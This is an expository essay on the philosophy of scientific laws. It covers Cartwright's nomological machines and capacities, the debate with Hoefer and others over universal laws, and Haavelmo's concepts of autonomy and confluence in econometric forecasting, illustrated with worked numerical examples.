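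Cartwright's view is harder to defend when forces balance. Forster (1988) discussed a cup on a table, where the table's upward push cancels gravity. If only the total force is real, no force acts on the cup. The stationary cup is poor evidence for the component forces, because it would stay still whether each was 2 N or 3 N. But someone can take the table away and measure how the cup falls, or put a scale under it. Cartwright could say that the Earth and the table are the real causes and that together they produce no motion. But to explain what happens when the table is removed, she needs to know what gravity would do alone. When discussing carbon, she agreed that such facts matter to explanation and admitted that philosophers had no account of how they do.

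Other philosophers have agreed with Cartwright that component forces are not real. Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, found faults in her argument but reached the same conclusion on the ground that, if the components and the total force are all real, a single acceleration has more causes than it needs. Wilson did not think that rejecting component forces required rejecting the usual view of laws. *The Composition of Forces*, which defends the reality of both component and total forces, reports that most philosophers in the field think the composition of forces is a fiction.

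Cartwright later moved some way towards her critics. In *Causal powers*, she treats the laws of gravitation and of electric force as describing real contributions, distinct from the overall result. This fits her later theory of capacities, and it allows the law of gravitation to state a fact, though not one about how anything moves. Spurrett acknowledged that part of the remaining dispute was about the word "law". Neither side thinks the law of gravitation is enough by itself to predict what a body will do. A forecaster also needs a list of the other causes present and a rule for combining them.

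### Predictions and changes of theory

Nugayev (1992), in *How the Laws of Physics Can Be Confronted with Experience*, accepted much of Cartwright's criticism of the covering-law model but complained that she paid too much attention to explanation and too little to prediction. If fundamental laws only organized what physicists already knew, they could not correctly predict the results of experiments not yet performed. One of Nugayev's examples is the faint radiation that fills space, which physicists predicted in the 1940s from the theory of a hot early universe and detected in the 1960s. Cartwright agreed that fundamental laws have great predictive power. She could add that physicists derive each prediction using a model built for the case, and that an experiment tests what the model yields. This answer is weaker for new phenomena than for known ones, because nobody could have adjusted the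 model to fit a result that was still unknown.

Nugayev also argued that physicists test fundamental laws by changing theories. An experiment can refute a model derived from a law without refuting the law. But when physicists apply two fundamental theories to the same subject and get contradictory results, at least one of the theories has to change. Newton's theory of gravitation conflicted with special relativity, and Einstein's first attempts to combine them failed to account for a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit. This work eventually led to general relativity. The example shows that physicists can have good reason to give up a fundamental law, but not that its successor is true. Nugayev noted that general relativity had still not been reconciled with quantum theory.

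His remaining example concerns Cartwright's claim that theoretical treatments, unlike causal stories, do not compete. Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein gave incompatible theoretical treatments of the same experiments on light and motion. But Lorentz's theory included an ether, a medium filling space, and Einstein's did not. They disagreed partly about what exists, and Cartwright would expect accounts to compete over that.

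### How far the laws reach

Cartwright later used these arguments to support the view that the world is a patchwork, with pockets of order that are not united by universal laws. She used the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's example of a banknote dropped into the wind. She argued that mechanics has no model of the banknote's flight, so there is no reason to think that the laws of mechanics determine where it lands.

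Spurrett, in *Fundamental Laws and the Completeness of Physics*, objected that patchy knowledge does not show that nature is patchy. Drawing on Roy Bhaskar, he argued that experiments make sense only if the causes they reveal also operate outside the laboratory. Experimenters shut out interference because those causes normally act together with others. Experiments on falling bodies and moving air let physicists explain why the banknote's path is practically impossible to predict. Spurrett did not claim to have refuted Cartwright, and thought the same evidence allowed both views. Hoefer, in *For Fundamentalism*, also defends universal laws.

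Walmsley put much the same objection to Cartwright. Cartwright agreed that the lack of a model does not prove that the laws fail, but she asked what grounds anyone has for believing that they hold, and called it a matter of "how big an induction you want to make". She would extend the laws only to the kinds of model that have worked repeatedly, such as those for rigid rods, springs and compact masses. This leaves her with the difficulty that Mill had with "adjacent" cases. A spacecraft on an untried route is a new case, but it is also a compact mass under familiar forces, and Cartwright's rule allows a prediction about it only if we classify it the second way.

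### The looser sense of "phenomenological"

Scientists often call a formula phenomenological when someone has fitted it to data without deriving it from theory. Hooke's law was phenomenological in this sense in 1678. In Cartwright's book, a phenomenological law may follow from a model that uses fundamental equations, but it must describe the real case correctly. A formula that is phenomenological only in the first, looser sense may describe the real case incorrectly, as the spring's bend above 6 N showed. Later sections use the word in this looser sense.

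## Cartwright's nomological machines

If the law of gravitation does not by itself describe how anything moves, something else has to account for the regular motion of the planets. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of her book *The Dappled World*, Cartwright (1999) traced regularities to stable arrangements of things. She treated the powers of things as basic, whereas philosophers usually treat laws as basic and explain events by them. By a law she meant a regular association between properties, such as measurable ones, that holds either every time or with a fixed probability. On her view, a law holds only where things with steady powers work together repeatedly in favourable circumstances. Such an arrangement, like the spring on its firm support, is a nomological machine (from *nomos*, the Greek word for law).

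### The parts of the definition

Cartwright defines a nomological machine as "a fixed (enough) arrangement of components, or factors" that have "stable (enough) capacities". When it operates repeatedly in the right sort of "stable (enough) environment", it produces the regular behaviour that scientists record as laws.

The arrangement matters because the same components can be useless if they aren't put together properly. Resistors and capacitors in a paper bag conduct no current, but once they are wired into a circuit, an engineer can calculate the current through it. Cartwright also applies the idea to economic arrangements, such as lenders and borrowers under a debt contract.

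A capacity is what a thing can do because of some feature, such as its mass or charge. Cartwright, in *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, compares capacities to what Mill called tendencies. She counts a capacity as stable when the feature makes the "same contribution" across a wide range of arrangements, whatever the overall effect. Her examples of loose, everyday capacities are her own irritability and her husband's inaccuracy, which she says people who work with them have seen in a hundred different ways. The capacity of charged bodies to attract and repel is more useful to a scientist. Physicists can tell independently that a body is charged, calculate the exact strength of the force with Coulomb's law, and combine it with other forces by vector addition. They can then predict what an arrangement will do before anyone builds it.

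Shielding is the absence of outside influences that would disturb the machine. Without it, even the right parts in the right places will not behave regularly. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, but Cartwright warns that a body will not accelerate as calculated if the wind is blowing too hard. Most physicists would count the wind as one more force, as they would with Neurath's banknote.

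The definition requires repeated operation because a single run produces an event, not a regularity. Some machines run many times, but others run only once, such as Pemberton and Cartwright's example of a germinating seed. In that case, the regularity holds across many seeds of the same kind. A capacity can also exist without any regularity. Cartwright describes a camping torch that lights when she turns a crank, but only if the battery is low. She never turns the crank because she always checks the battery before setting out, but the torch still has the capacity to light that way.

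The word "enough" appears three times because no real machine is perfectly fixed, stable or isolated. How much is enough depends on the regularity wanted. Pemberton and Cartwright imagine a machine that throws cricket balls over the boundary of the field for catching practice. Wind, humidity and insects alter the path of every ball, but only a rare accident, such as hitting a pigeon, stops one from crossing the boundary. The environment is stable enough for the rule that the ball crosses the boundary, but not for one about where it lands to the nearest centimetre.

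This flexibility can limit the definition's use in prediction. People often judge whether an arrangement is stable enough by seeing whether the regularity appears, and then they cannot use the arrangement to predict the regularity. Cartwright has called her own definition "reasonable but unenlightening", since it identifies a machine by what the machine produces.

### Kepler's ellipses and the orbit of Uranus

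Kepler found that Mars orbits the sun in an ellipse, with the sun at one focus. To explain this, Newton needed two bodies and an attraction between them. A stone whirling on a string moves in a circle only because the string keeps pulling it away from a straight path, and gravity does the same for a planet. Newton showed that an elliptical orbit requires a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and that such a force can produce an ellipse if the planet's initial motion is suitable.

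The ellipse also needs shielding, since any other massive body would pull the planet off it. Hoefer points out that nothing can screen a process from gravity, but other bodies are far enough away and small enough in mass to have little effect. Even at its closest, Jupiter pulls on Mars with only about one six-thousandth of the sun's force, so the ellipse is a very good approximation, though not exact.

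Kepler's third law, which relates the time a planet takes to orbit the sun to the size of its orbit, needs a similar qualification of "enough", because it is exact only if the planet's mass is negligible. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so it completes its orbit of nearly twelve years about two days sooner than a very light planet would on the same path.

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Alexis Bouvard compiled tables of its expected positions, but the planet gradually departed from them. Either gravity worked differently so far from the sun, or astronomers had left something out of their description of the solar system. Bouvard suspected an unseen planet. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where it would have to be and sent the position in a letter to Johann Galle in Berlin. Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position in September 1846, on the night he received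 the letter.

The physicist Richard Feynman took the discovery of Neptune as evidence of the power of laws, because people who trust a law can use its apparent failure to discover something new. Cartwright concluded instead that the astronomers had described the machine wrongly. They had assumed that Uranus was shielded from any further large body, and the discovery of Neptune showed that it was not.

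Both readings fit the history, and Feynman's point holds even on Cartwright's reading. Le Verrier could calculate the unseen planet's position only by assuming that it would attract Uranus as the known planets attract one another. Cartwright acknowledges that physicists usually justify this assumption by saying that gravitation is universal. She replies that a weaker assumption would have been enough, and she is right for a planet of a familiar kind in the same solar system.

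The same reasoning has also failed. The American astronomer Percival Lowell proposed a further planet to explain remaining discrepancies in the orbits of the outer planets, and Clyde Tombaugh's discovery of Pluto in 1930 seemed to confirm this. But the discovery of Pluto's moon in 1978 let astronomers estimate Pluto's mass, which was far too small to cause the discrepancies. Measurements from the Voyager 2 spacecraft later showed that astronomers had slightly overestimated Neptune's mass. An irregularity is evidence of an error somewhere, which may be a missing body, a wrong value for a known one or, as with Mercury, a fault in the theory of gravitation.

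Someone who had only the past positions of Uranus could have fitted a new curve to them and would have had no reason to look for another planet. Le Verrier knew enough about the solar system as a machine to calculate what kind of disturbance would produce the errors in Uranus's predicted positions.

### Capacities and the taxation paradox

Capacities, in Cartwright's sense, can show up in many kinds of behaviour, whereas philosophers usually tie a disposition such as fragility to just one. A fragile glass breaks when struck. Cartwright borrows an illustration from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who noted that a baker can be baking at this moment but a grocer cannot be "grocing", only selling sugar or weighing tea.

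Towfic Shomar, who worked with Cartwright, devised an arrangement in which the repulsion between two electrons brings them closer together. The electrons start at rest in a cylinder with one open end. The repulsion drives one of them out into a magnetic field, which bends its path round into a chamber attached to the cylinder. With suitable dimensions, the electron ends up nearer to the other one than it was at the start. Coulomb's law gives the force correctly throughout, but nobody could predict the motion without knowing the apparatus.

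Her economic example is a paradox described by Francis Edgeworth. He showed that a railway monopoly might respond to a tax on first-class tickets by lowering both its first-class and third-class fares, although people expect a tax on a good to raise its price. The American economist Edwin Seligman mocked this result as a gift to weary treasury secretaries. In 1932 Harold Hotelling showed that something similar can happen when many firms compete.

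The following made-up numbers show how. Let q₁ and q₂ be the quantities of two goods, p₁ and p₂ the prices in pounds that buyers will pay, and s₁ and s₂ the prices that firms need to receive:

p₁ = 130 − q₁ − 2q₂  and  p₂ = 170 − 2q₁ − 5q₂

s₁ = 30 + 5q₁ + 2q₂  and  s₂ = 70 + 2q₁ + q₂

The goods are substitutes, so buyers will pay less for one when there is more of the other. They also compete for the same materials, so making more of one raises the cost of the other. Without a tax, supply matches demand at 10 units of each good and a price of £100. A tax of £10 on each unit of good 1 means p₁ must exceed s₁ by £10. The last row of the table shows the same tax in an economy with the same starting prices and quantities, but where the goods do not affect each other (p₁ = 110 − q₁ and s₁ = 50 + 5q₁).

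| | Units of good 1 | Price of good 1 | Units of good 2 | Price of good 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10 | £100 | 10 | £100 |
| Tax on good 1, goods interact | 7 | £99 | 12 | £96 |
| Tax on good 1, no interaction | 8.3 | £101.67 | 10 | £100 |

When the goods interact, the tax on good 1 leads firms to make 3 fewer units of it, which alone would raise its price by £3. But making fewer units also frees materials, so firms make 2 more units of good 2, and this lowers what buyers will pay for good 1 by £4. The price of good 1 therefore falls by £1 despite the tax.

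An official who had watched taxes raise prices in a hundred markets like the one in the last row would have observed a genuine regularity, but that regularity would give the wrong answer for the interacting goods. Armstrong and Vickers (2023), in *Multiproduct Cost Pass-Through*, proved that for any monopolist selling at least one pair of substitutes, some pattern of costs would produce the paradox. Neither this proof nor such examples show how often the paradox occurs.

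Cartwright concluded that the same capacity of the tax is at work whether prices rise or fall. This fits her idea of a "same contribution" only if one chooses the contribution carefully. The tax creates a £10 gap between what buyers pay and what firms receive in both economies, but its effect on the price differs even in direction, and Cartwright calculates the strength of that effect from the supply and demand in each economy. If the capacity were only a capacity to affect prices in some way, knowing about it would hardly help anyone forecast them.

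Empiricist philosophers object more generally that all the evidence for a capacity comes from how things have behaved, so a full record of behaviour should make talk of capacities unnecessary. Cartwright answered that nobody has a record free of such talk. People observe that a pinch hurts or that an aspirin relieves a headache, and these descriptions already involve what things can do. Her reply makes capacities harder to eliminate, but it does not provide a way to know them independently of experience. Anyone who relies on a capacity in a new arrangement is still extrapolating from the arrangements in which people have observed it.

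### Does every regularity need a machine?

Cartwright's strongest conclusion is that "you cannot get a regularity without a nomological machine". She based it on a prediction about regularities that people consider highly reliable and feel they understand. If people can explain such a regularity, their explanation will describe something that can reasonably be called a nomological machine. Even when they think it needs no explanation, there will be a machine, but one so simple, like a lever, that nobody notices the conditions it needs. Because nomological machines seem to be rare, she also concluded that much of nature is not regular.

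Cartwright's evidence is a selected sample because it includes only regularities that people feel they understand, and understanding a regularity often means having found the arrangement behind it. Similarly, a detective who finds fingerprints at the scene of every solved burglary cannot conclude that all burglars leave them, because burglaries without fingerprints are harder to solve.

The history of science gives Cartwright somewhat better evidence. Gregor Mendel reported regular patterns of inheritance in 1865, before anyone could explain them, so they were not picked out for coming from a known machine. As Leuridan (2010) recounts in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues later explained both the patterns and their exceptions by the behaviour of chromosomes. But a list of such successes leaves out the regularities that remain unexplained.

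The claim may also be true by definition. If any source of regular behaviour counts as a machine, no regularity could be a counterexample. The claim has content only where someone can describe the parts, the arrangement and the possible disturbances without mentioning the regularity, as Newton could for Kepler's ellipses.

Radioactive decay is a harder case. Half of any large sample of carbon-14 decays in about 5,700 years. An atom that has lasted 10,000 years is no more likely to decay next year than a new one, so nothing inside it seems to be wearing out. Cartwright cannot dismiss this regularity as chance, because her definition of a law includes fixed probabilities. Cartwright and Merlussi (2016) also accept that an atom's decay within a given period is contingent, while the probability of that decay is not.

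She could reply that an atomic nucleus has parts and that its surroundings sometimes matter. Stripping a rhenium-187 atom of all its electrons reduces its half-life from about 40 billion years to about 33 years. This reply does not help with the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. It has no known parts and lasts about 2.2 millionths of a second on average. If a muon in empty space counts as a machine with a single component, the word "arrangement" adds nothing to the account.

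Leuridan raises a more general difficulty, which is that a machine can hardly behave regularly unless most of its parts do. If each part acted at random, regardless of the others and of its own past, a steady result would be very unlikely. So if every regularity needs a machine, the regular behaviour of the parts needs further machines, and so on. Either this series never ends, or it ends in regularities without machines. Leuridan allows that the series could be endless and claims only that regularities without machines are possible.

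Cartwright would end the series with capacities, which she considers more basic than regularities. This avoids the contradiction but makes little difference to a forecaster. A part that does the same thing whenever nothing interferes is as predictable as one that follows a simple law, and physicists can rely on the muon's lifetime without knowing of any arrangement that produces it. The strong claim may be true, but neither Cartwright's survey nor the idea of a capacity establishes it.

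### Hoefer's defence of universal laws

Hoefer accepts much of Cartwright's description of scientific practice but thinks that universal laws explain the machines themselves. On this view, exact mathematical laws hold everywhere, and their consequences happen to be simple in the solar system but can be very complicated elsewhere. *Reduction to the Fundamental*, a lecture on the dispute, gives the example of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. It follows Newton's laws, but the lower weight's path is so tangled that someone who saw only the path might not suspect any simple law behind it.

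Hoefer's main example is the hydrogen atom, made of one proton and one electron. Physicists can solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, exactly for this atom. The solution describes a stable atom with energy levels of −13.6/n² electronvolts, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the electron drops from the third level to the second, the atom should emit 1.89 electronvolts as red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, and glowing hydrogen does emit this light.

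If we read Coulomb's law as describing a capacity of opposite charges to attract, we would expect the electron to fall into the proton. Adding that protons and electrons also have a capacity to form stable atoms only restates what needs explaining. According to Hoefer, saying more requires writing down the equation and solving it, so the law explains more than the capacity does.

The example shows that a list of familiar capacities is not enough, but it does not show that physicists can do without capacities. To apply the equation to hydrogen, they have to include a term from Coulomb's law for the electrical attraction between the proton and electron. The equation is also not quite exact for real hydrogen, because precise measurements show a fine structure in the spectral lines that it does not predict. This would not trouble Hoefer, who regards quantum mechanics as a false theory that comes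 close to the truth in some areas and believes that better mathematical laws will eventually replace it.

Hoefer argues primarily from simplicity. Everything consists of the same few kinds of particle, and a hydrogen atom in a laboratory seems much the same as one in a living room. If a mathematical law governs the atom in the laboratory, the simplest hypothesis is that it also governs the other. In a reply printed with Hoefer's essay, Cartwright objected that the two atoms are under different influences. For the Schrödinger equation to hold in the living room, it would need terms for everything there that affects the atom, and she doubted that physicists could always supply them. In her view, Hoefer's hypothesis is not simple, because it assumes that if a theory can represent some of the relevant influences, it can represent all of them.

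Hoefer also complained that Cartwright's limits on extrapolation come close to trusting a law only where somebody has shown that it holds, which would mean making no inductions at all. His example is the explosion of petrol in an engine. If we may believe that the Schrödinger equation holds inside the cylinder only after a physicist has used it to model the explosion, then we may believe in universal laws only after physicists have derived all of chemistry and much else from them. Even people who believe in such laws do not expect that derivation.

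Cartwright replied that she does extrapolate beyond the tested cases, including outside the laboratory. She accepts that a theory holds wherever its concepts can correctly describe all the relevant features of a situation. This answers the charge that she refuses to make inductions, but people facing an untested case may still not know whether they have identified all the relevant features. The astronomers who trusted Bouvard's tables, for example, had the concepts needed to describe Neptune but did not know it existed.

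The disagreement about universal laws remains open. Hoefer concedes that if physics would never improve on its present theories, he would accept Cartwright's view as more accurate. He also recommends her philosophy of science "wholeheartedly" to engineers and experimenters. Forecasters are in much the same position, because they too must work with current knowledge.

### The weaker claim

Cartwright's later work often makes a more modest claim. Pemberton and Cartwright say that "most of the regularities" that scientists represent as laws come from nomological machines. *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation* (Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten 2018) describes her as aiming to show that most of the laws people make practical use of depend on special arrangements, in contrast to laws such as Newton's and Coulomb's, which one may imagine holding without any arrangement.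 This claim allows for muons and even for universal laws, since it is only that most regularities outside basic physics depend on an arrangement that something could disturb.

Pemberton and Cartwright give an example from public health. A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave mothers money and taught them about nutrition, and malnutrition among their children fell markedly. The same measures failed in Bangladesh. There, according to Pemberton and Cartwright, mothers-in-law controlled the family's money and men did the shopping, so teaching the mothers had little effect. On this account, the family was the nomological machine, and the programme had worked through a part of it that was arranged differently in Bangladesh. This explanation came after the failure, so other differences between the two places may also have contributed. But the result in Tamil Nadu was real, and more data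 from there would not have revealed that the programme would fail in Bangladesh.

Hoefer could accept all of this. Even if universal laws govern every atom in both places, they do not determine who buys the food. Believing in universal laws is therefore no reason to assume that a particular arrangement will last or that it exists elsewhere.

If a pattern depends on an arrangement, the observations can stay the same until the arrangement breaks down, as with the sound of Niagara Falls. This is enough to raise Mill's doubt about extending the pattern to new times and places, whether or not there are universal laws.

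How much to doubt that a pattern will continue depends on the arrangement that produces it. The planets have kept nearly the same orbits for a very long time, while household customs can differ from one region to the next. Some regularities survive even when the parts that produce them are replaced. The weaker claim therefore gives no reason to expect any particular pattern to fail soon.

People can rely on a machine without understanding it. Cartwright and colleagues point out that people can use markers, which are visible signs that the right kind of machine is present, and cautions about what would damage it. A gardener can tell an acorn from a nasturtium seed and know which plant each will produce, without knowing how seeds work. The gardener can also learn not to plant acorns that still float after a day in water.

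Markers are reliable only while they accompany the right arrangement. The programmes in Bangladesh and Tamil Nadu had the same visible target, mothers with young children, but households functioned differently in the two places. Forecasters face this problem over time, because the arrangement can change while its outward signs stay the same. Pemberton and Cartwright advise people who use mathematical models for prediction to watch closely whether the machine remains stable during the forecast period. If the predictions go wrong, they should look for a change, such as a new technology or a shift in tastes, and update the model. Such monitoring can limit the damage from a bad forecast, but people may already have acted on the forecast by the time the errors appear.

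## Autonomy: how well a relation survives changes elsewhere in a system

Some regularities depend on much more of a system's arrangement than others. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo proposed comparing relations by how many changes elsewhere in a system each would survive, which he called a relation's autonomy. Autonomy matters in econometrics, the statistical study of economic relations, because nearly everything in an economy depends on many other things, any of which may change.

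Haavelmo started from an experience he thought every economic researcher had probably had. Theory suggests that some quantity depends on many others, but a much simpler relation with fewer variables fits the data well. This relation often breaks down when the researcher uses it to predict new data. A different simple relation may fit the new data.

### The pedal and the speed

Haavelmo illustrated the problem with the example of a car. Suppose someone drives it repeatedly along a flat, dry road and records the maximum speed for each position of the accelerator pedal. The relation between pedal and speed might be very accurate, and might be enough to drive at any chosen speed. But Haavelmo would not advise anyone who wanted to understand cars to measure it, because it does not explain how the car works inside and could fail as soon as any working part changed. The relation has very little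 autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations in the car also hold.

The laws of thermodynamics and of friction are much more autonomous than the pedal table. They describe how some parts of the car work regardless of what happens in other parts, so they still apply when a brake sticks or a tyre loses air. But someone who knew only these laws could not say how far to press the pedal to reach 80 kilometres an hour, just as the law of gravitation does not by itself determine how a body will move. The most autonomous relations in a system often do not give a forecast directly.

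Haavelmo took the term "autonomy", and many of the ideas, from his teacher Ragnar Frisch. Frisch's memorandum *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1938) discussed the work of the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who had fitted equations to statistics on booms and slumps for the League of Nations. Frisch thought Tinbergen's work might be the most important recent advance in the study of business cycles. But he denied that it tested theories of them, because Tinbergen had more or less taken for granted that the curves he fitted to data were the same kind of relation as those in the theories.

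### Counting the structures in which a relation holds

To define autonomy, Haavelmo used the idea of a structure, the system of relations that describes how people in an economy decide to buy and produce, together with the technology and laws that limit them. "Structure" is thus another name for generating conditions. The definition has four steps:

1. Imagine the class of all structures that might describe the economy, at least approximately, in any situation that could conceivably arise in practice.
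2. Give every part of this class a size, such that a part containing another is at least as large as the one it contains.
3. Pick out all the structures in which a particular relation holds.
4. The larger this part is compared with the whole class, the more autonomous the relation.

Suppose an economy consists of three relations, and each could take either its present form or one other. There are then eight possible structures. Each relation keeps its present form in four of them, but all three do so in only one. If we weight the structures equally, a pattern that depends on all three relations keeping their present forms has a quarter of the autonomy of any one of them.

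Real structures have no given size, and although Haavelmo suggested that size might mean importance or credibility, he gave no rule for measuring either. Counting all eight structures equally is misleading if one of the three relations almost never changes. The definition clearly ranks one relation above another only when the first holds in every structure where the second does, and in some others.

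Haavelmo called a relation confluent if it comes from combining two or more relations in the system. The pedal table is confluent because it combines the effects of the engine, the gears, the tyres and the road. According to Haavelmo, a confluent relation usually has less autonomy than each of the relations it combines, and never more.

Haavelmo's claim that a derived relation is usually less autonomous than its sources is right, but his claim that it is never more autonomous is too strong. Suppose Ann always pays 60 per cent of a restaurant bill and Ben pays 40 per cent. It follows that their payments add up to the bill. If they switch to paying half each, both original relations fail but the derived one survives, because the restaurant insists on full payment. The stronger claim is true only if a derived relation counts as holding only where its sources hold, which is how Haavelmo counted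 in one of his own examples. A forecaster does not care why the total is right, so a derived relation can be more dependable for forecasting than its sources.

### How a trend arises from outside variables

The next step in Haavelmo's argument explains how a simple trend can appear in a system whose relations do not mention time at all. Suppose a system has n quantities, x₁ to xₙ, linked by m equations, where m is smaller than n:

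f₁(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0,  …,  fₘ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0

The remaining n − m quantities come from outside the system, as the weather does for a farm. It may be possible to solve the equations so that each of the m inside quantities depends only on the outside ones:

x₁ = u₁(xₘ₊₁, …, xₙ),  …,  xₘ = uₘ(xₘ₊₁, …, xₙ)

The solved equations fit the data exactly as well as the original ones. But if only f₁ changes, the other m − 1 original equations still hold, while some or all of the solved equations fail, because each may have been derived using f₁.

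The outside quantities can move in any way, and they may happen to follow regular paths over time. If they do, many further relations appear in the data. For example, we might be able to write x₁ as a function of xₙ alone. Such a relation holds only while the outside quantities stay on their paths, so we cannot use its past success to predict what happens when one of them leaves its path.

Numbers make this easier to see. Let a quantity y depend on two outside quantities, a and b:

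y = 2a + 3b

Suppose that so far a = t and b = 2t, where t is time. Then the data fit y = 8t and y = 4b equally well. The table also shows what happens if b stops growing at t = 10.

| t | a | b | True y (2a + 3b) | 8t | 4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 11 | 11 | 20 | 82 | 88 | 80 |
| 15 | 15 | 20 | 90 | 120 | 80 |

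Up to t = 10, all three formulas fit perfectly. At t = 15, the true value is 90, but the time trend gives 120 and the formula based on b alone, y = 4b, gives 80. That formula also fails if someone raises b by 1 and leaves a alone, since y then rises by 3 instead of 4. Its coefficient is 1 too high because a had always grown alongside b.

More readings of the same kind would not have helped, because infinitely many formulas fit the data before t = 10 perfectly: every y = pa + qb with p + 2q = 8. A single irregular reading would have been more useful. If a had been 6 when b was 10, y would have been 42, while both simple formulas would have given 40. Data with some independent ups and downs can therefore be better evidence about what produces a trend than very smooth data.

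Researchers may also be tempted to leave variables out when the data are smooth. If y = 4b fits perfectly, a researcher might reasonably drop a from the analysis. Haavelmo warned that economists who simplify in this way can discard the parts of a theory that would have explained a later break.

Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the result would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much it contributed to the variation in a particular set of data. The slope of a road has a large potential influence on a car's speed, but it has no factual influence in tests on a flat road, so the records of those tests would contain no evidence that slope matters.

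The list of factors with some potential influence may have no end, but Haavelmo thought that only a few of them usually vary enough to matter. He said that economists who try to list the important factors soon run out of ideas, and often find that many of the factors they listed had practically no factual influence. Simple relations are possible because they can leave out factors that barely vary, but they can fail if one of those factors starts to vary after decades of staying constant.

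### Interest rates and prices

The confluent formula gave the wrong size for the effect of b in the numerical example, and it can also give the wrong direction. Haavelmo showed this with a simplified version of a theory by the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. In the model, prices rise when banks lend more than people save, and fall when banks lend less. A higher interest rate encourages saving and discourages borrowing. Lending and saving match at one rate, which Wicksell called the normal rate.

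Suppose that for some years the banks protect their reserves by following a rule: they raise the interest rate whenever lending exceeds saving and lower it whenever lending falls short. Suppose also, with made-up numbers, that each £1 billion of excess lending raises the price index by 2 points a year and leads the banks to raise the rate by 1 percentage point a year. Prices and interest rates will then rise and fall together in the records, with the index moving 2 points for every percentage point on the rate.

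If the banks gave up their rule and set the interest rate well above normal, lending would fall short of saving and prices would fall, although someone who knew only the records might conclude that higher rates push prices up. The observed relation was real and would have kept predicting prices as long as the banks kept to the rule. It was confluent because it combined the effect of lending on prices with the banks' policy.

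Haavelmo added that nobody can tell an autonomous equation from a confluent one from its form alone. In the model, excess lending is proportional to the gap between the actual rate and the normal rate, however the two rates move. If excess lending and the gap both grew in a straight line over time, an equation of the same form would fit for that reason alone, and it would fail once the banks chose a different path for the actual rate.

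Economists paid little attention to autonomy for decades. Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo’s Econometric Thought*, says that it became a major concern only with Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that changes in economic policy alter the relations economists use to judge policy.

### Possible changes and actual changes

Haavelmo distinguished a relation's autonomy, which concerns all the changes that might happen, from its persistence, which is how long it has in fact held. Persistence depends on the changes that do happen, so a relation with hardly any autonomy can last for a very long time if nothing disturbs it. In the example above, y = 8t would hold for a thousand years if a and b kept growing at the same rates.

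An autonomous relation can also fail early. The equation y = 2a + 3b holds for any values of a and b, so it survives any change in their paths. But if a new technique halved the effect of a, the equation would become y = a + 3b, and the old version would immediately be wrong. If nothing else changed, y would still follow a straight line, but it would grow by 7 per unit of time instead of 8.

Haavelmo observed that the two properties coincide when researchers look for relations that are autonomous with respect to the changes most likely to occur. This is good practical advice, but researchers must then judge which parts of the system are likely to change, and a record in which those parts have not yet changed is weak evidence of whether they will.

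Haavelmo thought method could help little in finding autonomous relations. He called the task "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art". Any system of relations might follow from a more basic and more autonomous one, so autonomy is always relative to the changes under consideration. For example, the rule that a particular spring stretches 0.6 cm for each newton fails if someone changes the wire. The engineers' formula for stiffness still holds after that change, but it fails when the load exceeds the elastic limit.

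This concession makes Haavelmo's account more honest but less useful for settling disagreements, because two economists can accept the definition, look at the same data and still dispute which relation is autonomous. Haavelmo expected economic theory to guide the choice. Hoover finds, however, that neither Haavelmo nor his colleagues at the Cowles Commission, an American research group that developed his methods, explained clearly what the theory rested on. Qin (2014), in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, reports that the terms "autonomy" and "confluence" have since disappeared from textbooks, partly because textbooks treat theoretical models as correct from the start. A student who assumes that the model is correct has no reason to ask which of its relations would survive a change.

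### What a forecaster needs

Someone who only wants a forecast can fairly object that autonomy doesn't matter while the system stays the same. The driver on the flat, dry road gets the right speed from the table. Haavelmo required only that there be "a certain persistence in the type of mechanism" behind the figures, not that the forecaster know the mechanism.

Knowing the structure may not change the forecast. At t = 10, a forecaster who knows that y = 2a + 3b has to predict a and b before predicting y. If this forecaster extends the past growth of both to t = 15, the result is 2 × 15 + 3 × 30 = 120, the same as the time trend gives. When b stops growing, both forecasts are wrong by 30.

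The difference appears when there is news about a or b. Suppose both forecasters learn at t = 10 that b is about to stop growing. The one who knows the structure can keep y = 2a + 3b and replace b = 2t with b = 20 to get y = 2t + 60, which correctly gives 90 at t = 15. The one who has only y = 8t can see that the news may matter but cannot work out how much. This forecaster will see at t = 11 that y is 82 instead of 88, but will still not know whether the shortfall is temporary.

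The economist Tjalling Koopmans had a similar idea of autonomy. In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the statistician Herman Wold described it as being able to take a relation out of one model and insert it in another. Haavelmo suggested in the same discussion that the link between the past and a new economic regime may be a single parameter, such as the 3 in the example, rather than the expected value of y given another variable. Wold objected that a predictive relation can also survive a change of regime. The example supports both points, because the expected value of y given b alone changes when b stops growing, but the expected value given a and b together does not.

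Koopmans had already considered the forecaster's objection in *Measurement Without Theory* (1947), his review of *Measuring Business Cycles* (1946). In that book, Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell measured booms and slumps in great detail without a theory of what causes them. Koopmans accepted that this approach had once succeeded brilliantly, in Kepler's work on the planets, and that a regularity resulting from several patterns of behaviour will continue as long as each of those patterns does.

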